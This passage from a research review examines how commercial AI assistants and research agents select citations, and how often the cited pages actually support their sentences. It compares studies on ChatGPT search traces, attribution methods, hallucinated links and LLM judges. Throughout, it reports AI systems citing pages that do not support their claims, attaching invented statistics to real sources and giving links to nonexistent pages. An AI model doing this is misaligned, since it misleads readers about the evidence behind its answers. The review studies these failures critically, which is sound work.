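Activation patching requires access to the model's internals and a separate investigation of each model. A simpler test of faithfulness removes a passage and checks whether the answer changes. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a version that removes different combinations of sentences, measures how likely the model is to still give its original answer, and fits a linear model to estimate each sentence's effect. This takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how few model calls are needed to estimate the effect of removing each passage.

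*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compares such effects with the model's citations to find cited passages that had little influence on the answer and influential passages that the model didn't cite. In its worked example, one cited passage had a weak effect, while seven uncited ones changed the output. But the influence score depends mostly on how many words of the answer change, so a harmless rewording counts as influence. The cutoff for counting a passage as influential is usually the median score for that question, so about half the passages qualify by design. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions because each question would have required about eleven runs.

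Removing a passage may change nothing if another passage or the model's memory supplies the same information. A low score then correctly indicates that the model didn't need the passage, but the model may still have used it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of memory by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models questions with three passages from that collection and three from texts outside it. They used ContextCite and three other methods to identify which passages came from the collection. Every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 52%. None of the methods was designed for this task, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules that turned influence scores into labels. A passage from the collection could also influence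 an answer if the model hadn't learned its contents well.

Abbas and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they tried to identify the answers that came from memory. They used a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it with. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with all the passages and with none worked better, averaging 0.79.

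Even that comparison mainly detects what a model already knows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when the passages contained a false value, it followed them in 191 of those cases. It answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may therefore rely on a passage when its date is plausible and fall back on memory when it is not.

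## Which retrieved pages commercial assistants cite

The experiments on Qwen and Llama gave each model a fixed set of passages. A commercial assistant writes its own search queries and may retrieve dozens of pages, but the user usually sees only the few it cites. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered some of the hidden steps from the data that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser. The data include the queries, the retrieved pages and the references that ChatGPT selects.

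Jiang and colleagues collected the traces from four ChatGPT settings between March and July 2026. They took 80 questions from real conversations with search assistants, half in Chinese and half in English, and asked each one 20 times in GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They covered only 32 and 30 questions in the other two settings because OpenAI retired those settings before the collection was complete.

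| ChatGPT setting | Search queries per answer | Pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The Thinking setting often searches again after the first results. It retrieved three times as many pages as GPT-5.5 Instant but cited only about one more page. This comparison is rough because the Thinking setting answered a smaller set of questions. Users may see fewer citations than the table shows. ChatGPT can attach supporting pages to a reference it selects, and Jiang and colleagues count these as cited even if ChatGPT doesn't display them separately.

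ChatGPT almost always rewrote the question before searching. Only GPT-5.2 Instant searched for the user's exact words, and it did so in 5.5% of runs. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English in just over two-thirds of runs, so they could miss a Chinese page that answered the question perfectly.

### Different pages on every run

Asking the same question again produced a different set of pages. Over 20 runs of one question, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved 132 distinct pages on average. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run and 7.7% in 14 or more.

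The overlap between two GPT-5.5 runs averaged 0.29, measured like Small's relative co-citation as the number of pages in both runs divided by the number in either. If each run retrieved 20 pages, they would have about nine in common. Overlap was higher for websites (0.40) because the runs often found different pages on the same site.

The sources an assistant cites also vary when the same question is repeated. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Sielinski, who works for a vendor in this field, repeated questions about three consumer topics on nine consecutive days. Two answers to the same question had a median overlap in cited websites of about 0.3 on Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 on OpenAI's search and 0.5 on Perplexity. Sielinski also repeated one set of questions every ten minutes for four hours. The citations still varied, although few web pages would have changed in that time.

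Citations also vary when the search results stay the same. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved GPT-5.4's search results and had the model write its answer again from identical input. Whether it cited a particular page changed in 15% of cases. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of which pages an assistant tends to cite.

### What predicts a citation

Jiang and colleagues tested several signals that might distinguish cited pages from uncited ones. They scored each signal by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen cited page above a randomly chosen uncited one for the same question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

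The strongest signal of whether ChatGPT would cite a page was recurrence across runs. The study set aside one run, counted how many of the other 19 had also retrieved each of its pages, and used that count to predict whether ChatGPT cited the page in that run. It did the same for websites and for entities, which are the companies, products and other names in a page's title and search snippet.

| Signal | AUC, GPT-5.3 Instant | AUC, GPT-5.5 Instant |
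|---|---|---|
| Recurrence of the page | 0.619 | 0.651 |
| Recurrence of the website | 0.666 | 0.709 |
| Recurrence of the entity | 0.688 | 0.711 |
| Length of the snippet | 0.612 | 0.625 |
| Position in the results | 0.561 | 0.623 |

These scores are modest. An AUC of 0.65 means the cited page had the higher count in about 65 of 100 pairs. The scores for websites and entities may be higher partly because a website with several pages in the results has more chances both to recur and to be cited.

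Recurrence across runs can't influence ChatGPT directly, because the model has no access to what other runs retrieved. It must reflect something that affects both retrieval and citation, which could be good evidence, a close match in wording or a prominent website.

Snippet length is just as ambiguous. About 17% of cited snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of uncited ones. A long snippet has more room for the evidence a sentence needs, but it also has more words that could match the sentence.

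Much of the apparent effect of a page's search position on whether it is cited probably comes from search engines placing better pages higher. In the searches that Selvam and Ghosh recorded, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. They then took 113 pairs of pages that contained evidence for the same fact and swapped the two pages' positions. The higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), and in a further 56 pairs it made no difference on average.

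### Retrieval and memory in two markets

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity daily for 90 days. One set had 651 questions about home internet in the US, where a few large brands dominate, and produced 143,249 answers. The other had 55 questions about software that helps architecture and construction firms write proposals, a market of small, little-known vendors, and produced 14,850 answers. Chen and Koudas used small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, through the companies' APIs, so the consumer versions of these assistants may behave differently. They also run the platform that collected the answers, and the questions were for organisations that use it.

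To see which pages the assistant retrieved but did not cite, Chen and Koudas sent the home internet questions to ChatGPT's model 13 more times and recorded its searches. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, and every page it cited was among its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20.

They then asked why some pages are cited more often than others. Popular websites may receive more citations for reasons unrelated to the particular page, so they compared pages only with others on the same website. How often the repeated searches retrieved a page, and how often they placed it in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations over the 90 days (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). Fourteen features of the pages themselves explained 2.8%. In the software market the figures were 30%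 and 10.0%, and that difference could be due to chance.

What a page says helps determine whether ChatGPT retrieves it, so the comparison between retrieval and content is uneven. The fourteen features included length, headings, FAQ blocks and similarity to the questions, but none measured whether a page contains the answer, so the 2.8% is weak evidence of how much support matters.

Similarity to the questions was the only kind of feature with a robust effect on citations. Pages whose titles were one standard deviation more similar to a question received 14.1% more citations than other pages on the same website. When Chen and Koudas compared pages across websites, pages with FAQ blocks, which many marketers recommend, received 18.1% more citations. The difference disappeared when they compared pages within the same website, so FAQ blocks were probably more common on websites that assistants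 already cited often.

The model's memory affected the searches as well. Chen and Koudas asked each model which brands and websites it would recommend for each question, with search turned off. ChatGPT's model included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time if it had named that brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise. The odds of a citation were 1.6 times as high for websites it had named as for other websites at the same rank. A page can therefore have an advantage before the model reads it, though the websites a model names from memory may also be better sources.

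When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that was not in the question, 46% of the time no cited page named that brand. Many of these mentions presumably came from answers with no citations at all, which made up 31% of its answers about home internet. In the other 54% of mentions, at least one cited page named the brand but may not have supported what the answer said about it.

In the software market, ChatGPT's model had little information about most of the vendors and relied more on its search results. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited a third-party page that named the vendor, compared with about four times as high for internet providers.

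The clearest evidence of association comes from a controlled experiment in which Chen and Koudas wrote factual product profiles and asked models to rank them under different brand names. They told the models that the names were random and carried no information. One profile still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The facts were identical, so the name alone must have changed the ranking. But the experiment measured which products the model recommended, and hiding publishers' names had a much smaller effect than hiding brand names.

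### Words that pages share with prompts

The largest of these studies, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026), also found that matching the questions matters. Moore and Dunne collected about two million citations over six months from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, using prompts about business software. They work at Discovered Labs, which sells services to companies that want assistants to cite them.

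Their main analysis covers 4,015 pages belonging to the software companies or their competitors. For each page, they divided the number of words it shared with the whole set of prompts by the number of words in either. This word overlap was the strongest predictor among the features of the pages, with a coefficient of +0.37. They measured citations as log₂(1 + n), where n is a page's citation count, so an increase of one standard deviation in overlap multiplies 1 + n by

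2^0.37 ≈ 1.29,

or about 29% more citations for a page that already has many. The comparison is between pages on the same website.

Chen and Koudas used a similar method and found a smaller effect of word overlap, 9.1% per standard deviation. Similarity in meaning had a larger effect in their data. They also found that ChatGPT's search ranking followed similarity in meaning more closely than word overlap, although neither explained much of the ranking.

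Moore and Dunne's coefficient for word overlap stayed positive in a later month, but a model fitted to the earlier citations explained only 1.8% of the variation in the later ones. Word overlap may have a lasting influence on how often an assistant cites a page but be of little use for predicting it.

Moore and Dunne found that the website alone explained 32% of the variation in citations, and that adding every page feature raised this to 45%. Their statement that most of the variation lies between websites therefore holds only for the 45% they could explain. Chen and Koudas attributed only 13% of the variation to differences between websites in the home internet market and 9% in the software market. The two studies sampled and measured their pages differently, so it is hard to say which estimate is more accurate for assistants in general.

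The design is observational, as Moore and Dunne acknowledge. Companies that write pages in their customers' words may also write more useful pages.

### Pages that are cited and pages that shape the answer

A citation also doesn't show how much the page contributed to the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) distinguish selection, where an assistant chooses a page as a source, from absorption, where the page contributes language, facts or structure to the answer. They analysed 602 prompts on three platforms and scored the apparent influence of each cited page they could download.

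| Platform | Citations per prompt | Average influence score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Google | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, but their average score was more than four times as high as on the other platforms. The score is

influence = 0.20 × min(c/3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × p + 0.25 × w + 0.20 × h,

where c is the number of times the answer cites the page, s is how far into the answer the first citation comes, and p is the share of paragraphs that the page covers. The last two terms measure shared wording, with w for words and h for phrases of two or three words.

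More than half of the score therefore depends on where the citations are. A page that an answer cites three times, including at the start and in every paragraph, would score 0.55 even if it shared no words with the answer. A platform that cites fewer pages is likely to cite each one more often, so part of ChatGPT's lead may come directly from citing fewer pages.

The wording terms cannot distinguish real use of a page from post-rationalization, because a page added after the answer is written may still share its wording. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as an observable proxy and don't claim that it measures causal dependence.

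Perplexity's longer citation lists don't mean that its answers draw on more evidence, so comparing platforms by their citation totals can mislead. Removing retrieved pages and checking whether the answers change would be a better test of how much evidence they use.

A model can choose the right pages and still use them poorly. In Faizan and Alharthi's test of 7,405 questions, the citations matched the expected documents with an average score of 0.72 out of 1, but only 54% of the answers were marked correct. The scoring required a close match to the expected text, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently.

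### How to separate support from shared words

None of these observational studies checked whether the cited pages support the sentences that cite them. A page that answers a question will usually share words with it, turn up in many runs and rank near the top. An assistant that chose pages because they support its sentences would therefore produce much the same correlations as one that chose them by association.

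Evidence that refutes a claim can share as many words with the claim as evidence that supports it, as the swapped page about aspirin did. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measured this word overlap on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with evidence. The overlap averaged 0.064 for supporting evidence and 0.055 for refuting evidence.

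The same paper compared how well BM25 and a language model found the passage behind an answer. In the half of the test where the answer and the right passage shared the most words, both were right 88.6% of the time. In the other half, the language model found 64% of the passages and BM25 found 49%. The model could evidently do more than match words, but only the second half of the test showed this. The studies of commercial assistants did not sort their citations by how many words the answer and the source shared.

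Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, came closer to isolating the effect of shared words. They gave six models pairs of invented product reviews with the same facts and about the same length, but removed important query terms from one review in each pair. After adjusting for the order of the reviews, they found that the odds of a model's first citation going to the version with the terms ranged from 6 to 1 to 40 to 1. The researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells marketing software. Their result suggests that shared words can determine which of two pages with the same facts a model cites. Neither review had better evidence, so the result doesn't show what happens when the page that shares more words with the query has weaker support.

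Layout can also affect citation when the facts stay the same. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote one page from each of their pairs in two versions, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The rewriting also changed some of the wording, and it remained unclear whether structure affected whether the model cited the page at all.

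A better experiment would vary shared words and support separately. Researchers could save the searches from an assistant's real answer, as Selvam and Ghosh did, and edit one retrieved page. A second page that supports the answer would stay in place, so the model would always have a good source. Suppose the question is "Does Acme's fibre plan have a data cap?", the answer is no, and the edited page contains one of these passages.

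| Passage on the edited page | If support decides | If shared words decide |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's fibre plan does not have a data cap. | Cites | Cites |
| Acme never limits how much its fibre customers use the internet. | Cites | Seldom cites |
| Does Acme's fibre plan have a data cap? Ask before you sign up. | Does not cite | Cites |
| Acme opened three new shops in March. | Does not cite | Does not cite |

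If the model cited the third passage as often as the first, support would have little influence on which passages it cites. If it cited the second as often as the first and never cited the third, shared words would have little influence.

Besides controlling the page's length, layout and position, the researchers would need to generate several answers from each input, because citations vary by chance. They would also need people to judge support. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, a human reader rejected 10 of the 113 pairs that a language model had accepted, usually because the two pages shared a topic but did not state the same fact. The models that checked legal citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* had the same weakness.

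Saved searches hold the retrieved pages fixed, which, as Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, leaves out any effect that a change has on the search itself. To measure that effect, the researchers could put all four versions in a private search index, let the assistant write its own queries, and record how often it retrieves each version.

The same approach could explain why recurrence predicts citations. Researchers could choose two pages that readers have confirmed support the same fact, one that an assistant retrieves in almost every run and another that it retrieves only once. They would place both pages in the same saved search, in both orders. If the assistant cited them equally often, the likely explanation would be that recurring pages tend to contain better evidence. If it still favoured the recurring page, researchers could hide the website's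 name and reword the text to see whether the name or the wording attracted the citation.

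## Whether the cited pages support the sentences

The studies of commercial assistants recorded which pages the assistants cited, but not whether those pages support the answers. Other researchers have checked this, at first with human readers and later mostly with language models.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two usual measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Sentences that make no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?", don't count.

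Suppose an assistant describes an invented internet provider in five sentences with six citations.

| Sentence | Pages cited for it | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's fibre plan has no data cap. | Page A states this. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It costs $50 a month and includes a router. | Page B gives the price and page C mentions the router. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Installation takes a week. | Page D describes installation but not how long it takes. | No | 0 of 1 |
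| Acme serves Ohio and Texas. | Page E mentions only Ohio and page F reviews Acme's app. | No | 0 of 2 |
| Customers can cancel at any time. | None | No | – |

The scores are

recall = 2/5 = 40%,

precision = 3/6 = 50%.

Pages B and C each support only half of the same sentence. Both count because together they support all of it. Page E also supports half of its sentence, but it doesn't count because nothing supports the other half.

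An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it attached hundreds of pages to every sentence, its recall would be high and its precision low. If it wrote twenty sentences and gave one good citation, its precision would be 100% and its recall 5%.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates both measures in a benchmark called ALCE, which replaces the human reader with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. ALCE's rule for partial support is worded differently, but it would give the same two scores in this example.

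In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people audit the answers of four search assistants, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, to 1,450 questions each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some assistants copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which makes citations accurate but can fill an answer with irrelevant text.

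### Unsupported medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results for medicine in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their software, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into single statements and has a language model compare each one with the cited sources. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. About 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

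An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about GPT-4 with web search. The sources GPT-4 cited supported 69% of its statements, even though SourceCheckup counts support from any source in the answer, not just the nearest one. In 54% of answers, every statement was supported. The average answer had about six statements, so if the unsupported statements had been spread randomly across answers, only about one answer in nine would have been fully supported (0.69^6 ≈ 0.11).

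The unsupported statements were therefore concentrated in certain answers. One reason is that more than 20% of answers cited no sources, although the prompt requested them. Of the working pages that GPT-4 cited, only 4% supported none of the statements in the answer. Much of the low support probably came from missing citations, which are not evidence of how a model chooses a page.

### Relevant pages without support

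Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured topical relevance and support separately, which makes their study the most direct test of whether models cite pages that are merely on the right subject. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. Software then paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and gave each pair three scores:

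- whether the link works
- whether the page is about the same subject as the sentence
- whether the page supports the facts in the sentence.

A language model made the second and third judgements. A citation failed the third if the page contradicted the facts or did not mention them, or if the model's judgement was uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supports the facts | Gap between relevance and support, in points |
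|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 36.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 13.5 |
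| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 26.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 44.3 |

The eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 89% for relevance and 55% for support. The other three are open models that seldom produced a report with citations, so their scores are based on little data.

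Subtracting the share of citations with support from the share that were relevant gives the minimum share that led to a relevant page that did not support the sentence. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations were relevant and 47.7% had support, so at least 46.0% were relevant but unsupported, even if every supported citation was also relevant.

We would expect this pattern if models cite by association, but any search-based system should also produce high relevance. The search engine has already selected pages on the subject, so a model that picked its citations at random from the results might score almost as well for relevance. Onweller and colleagues did not score the pages that the models retrieved but didn't cite, so we can't tell how much better than random the models' choices were.

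The way the software pairs sentences with citations may also lower the support scores. When a citation comes after several uncited sentences, the software attaches it to all of them. If a four-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end, the citation may apply only to the last sentence, but the page is tested against all four.

The judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. It is unclear whether the judge of support had the same limit. If it did, the limit would widen the gap between relevance and support, because the start of a page usually shows its subject, while a particular date or figure may come much later.

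The sample also seems smaller than the paper suggests. The paper describes 130 research questions, but some of the reported success rates, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions. All of them fit a sample of 30. Differences between models with similar scores may therefore be due to chance, but a gap of about 30 points in most of the models is too consistent to be.

### Support after more searching

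Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, supports | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
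| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Relevance hardly changed, while support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's summary reports the average of these two falls, about 42%, which obscures how differently the two models behaved. The gap between relevance and support grew from 21 points to 83 for GPT-5.4 and from 20 to 42 for Claude.

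Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model is more likely to confuse its sources when it has more of them. Association could also cause such a decline, since every extra search adds pages that match the subject of a sentence without supporting it.

The reports may also have changed, because a model that has searched 100 times can write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. A longer report may also contain more uncited sentences for the software to attach to the next citation. The researchers could separate these explanations by having the model write the same set of claims each time and varying only the number of pages in view.

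The table has no confidence intervals, and some scores may come from very few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6% and Claude's 80.0% at two calls could be based on as few as 14 and 5 citations, respectively. The steady decline across seven settings is more convincing than any single row.

### Support from pages that the assistant did not cite

An assistant can also cite the wrong page from its search results, so that the citation doesn't support the sentence. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in real use. They collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants had searched the web for about 49,000 of the 845,000 replies, and the records include the search results. Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same four companies.

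They split answers into single claims and looked for support in a fixed order. They checked the citation right after the claim, then the other citations in the answer, and finally the pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Depending on the platform and setting,

- the attached citation supported 30% to 46% of claims
- another citation in the same answer supported a further substantial share
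- only uncited search results supported 14% to 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok
- at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support from any of these pages.

The paper describes the attached citations as the largest source of support throughout. That cannot be right where uncited pages supported 53% of claims, because the attached citations never supported more than 46%.

The share for attached citations is closer to recall than to precision, because a claim with no citation after it counts as unsupported by an attached citation. The low share therefore doesn't mean that most citations were wrong. When another citation in the answer supports the claim, the assistant may have chosen a good page and put the marker in the wrong place.

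The third group is more relevant to how models choose sources. For these claims, the assistant had retrieved a page that supported the claim but did not cite it. It may have used that page and cited another that looked more suitable. But ChatGPT retrieved about 28 pages per answer and cited four, so one of the about 24 uncited pages could easily contain a fact that the model knew from memory.

To avoid sending users' data to competing companies, Amani and colleagues also judged each platform with a model from its own company, such as an OpenAI model for ChatGPT and an Anthropic model for Claude. Differences between platforms may therefore partly reflect how strict the judges were.

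The assistants also favoured popular websites. Amani and colleagues found that cited pages generally came from sites ranked higher on Tranco, a popularity ranking, than those in the search results as a whole. They interpret this as a preference for authoritative sources, but a site such as Reddit can be popular without being authoritative. The comparison also does not adjust for what the pages contain, and pages on popular sites may answer the question better.

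Unsupported claims were less accurate as well as harder to check. On a five-point scale, claims in ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.47 for factual accuracy when the attached citation supported them and 2.84 when no page did. Claims that only an uncited page supported were nearly as accurate as those with supporting citations, at 3.33, but readers had no link to the evidence.

### Links to pages that may never have existed

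Some citations cannot support anything because their links do not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% failed, depending on the model. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified the address as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated.

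They describe these rates as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page that has disappeared can look like an invented one. Amani and colleagues' data give some idea of how often this happens. Using a similar test, they classified 2% of the links that ChatGPT had taken from its search results as hallucinated, although most of those pages presumably existed, since a search engine had returned them. Rates of 3% may therefore be largely error, but 13% is too high to explain this way.

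Rao and colleagues report that research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. But they tested only two agents. Google's hallucinated 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' links, while OpenAI's hallucinated 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search. The 10.7% figure therefore mostly reflects Google's agent rather than research agents in general.

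Broken links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three models test their links with a tool and revise their answers, the share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors. It also checks only whether a page exists. In Onweller and colleagues' study, only one of 2,159 checks on GPT-5.4's links failed, but fewer than half of the model's citations supported their sentences.

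### Where a research agent loses the source

A research agent often consists of several models. Typically, a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems of this kind to find which model introduced each error.

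They compared what each member wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types. Suppose the researcher's notes state that Acme has two million customers and cite page A. The orchestrator can go wrong in these ways:

- It writes that Acme has three million customers, which nothing in its input supports (hallucination).
- It takes a fact from a note that has no citation (reliance on uncited input).
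- It writes the correct figure but leaves out the citation (uncited output).
- It combines the figure with a fact from page B and cites only one of the two pages (insufficient citations).

The three systems had citation recall of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% on 20 research tasks. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the system's errors were hallucinations. In the other 69%, the text was faithful to what the writer had received, but the citations were missing or incomplete.

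Most of AI-Q's failures therefore came from losing track of sources. The second system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own internal notes, which no reader could look up. In the weakest system, TrajectoryKit, hallucinations made up 95% of errors, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model, which may explain why it failed differently.

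The method tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator because it starts from the final report, works backwards and stops at the first member whose output fails the test. If the researcher wrote a false note and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. When Hirsch and colleagues tested the members separately, 71% of the sampled sentences from AI-Q's researcher contained errors, compared with 31% from its orchestrator.

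Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on 50 tasks. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. Replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages raised recall to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. The standard errors for recall were between three and four points, so these improvements could be due to chance. The second remedy still makes sense, because members that condensed a single page made far fewer errors than those that combined several.

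### How reliable the judges are

Apart from the 2023 audit, these results depend mainly on language models that judge support. Wu and colleagues compared their judge with three doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. The judge agreed with individual doctors 85% of the time on average, as often as the doctors agreed with each other, so it was about as good as another doctor. It agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, but a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's opinion.

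The doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4's answers with web search that the judge had labeled unsupported, and agreed with 105 of those labels. False alarms were therefore rare in that sample. The review did not include statements that the judge had labeled supported, so it doesn't show how many unsupported statements the judge missed.

Amani and colleagues report 93% agreement between their judge and people, but this figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from 30 examples labelled by three of the researchers. The three agreed with one another 78% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.167.

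Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the examples have the same label. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement of 0.782 and a kappa of 0.167 imply chance agreement of about 0.74. If there were two possible labels, one of them made up about 85% of the researchers' labels. A judge that always gave that label would probably have matched the majority in at least 85% of cases, so 93% is only a modest improvement.

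Other judges were less accurate or less tested. Gao and colleagues report that ALCE's judge matched people on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Hirsch and colleagues' judge gave the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, though it had to choose among six labels. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but report no agreement rate.

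Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time, both when a page supports a sentence and when it doesn't. If 90% of citations really have support, the judge will report

0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 80.4%.

If the true share is 60%, the reported share will be 57.6%. Errors of this kind therefore lower the reported share for good systems but hardly change it for mediocre ones.

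Ordinary judging errors, at the rate that Wu and colleagues measured, are too rare to explain the gap that Onweller and colleagues found between relevance and support. For the eleven commercial models, average relevance was 89% and average support 55%. If every relevant page had supported its sentence, the judge would have had to reject almost four in ten good citations to produce these figures. A judge that saw only the start of each page might reject that many.

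### Comparison with human authors

These failure rates look much worse than those in medical papers, where Baethge and Jergas estimated that 17% of quotations contain an error and 8% contain a major one. Part of the difference arises because the medical studies checked statements that an author had deliberately linked to a reference, whereas the studies of models may also count uncited sentences or apply one citation to a whole paragraph.

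People usually judged the medical papers with the cited article in front of them, while a model judging a web page may receive only part of it, or an error message. The papers had also been edited and peer reviewed before anyone checked them. A fair comparison would have the same judge apply the same rules to reports by people and models on the same questions. Careful human authors would probably still do better than the weaker models, but the size of the difference is unknown.

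### Why a cited page may lack support

A citation is bad for the reader if the page does little to support the sentence, whatever the cause. To find out whether association was the cause, researchers need to know which other pages the model could have cited and why it cited the page it did.

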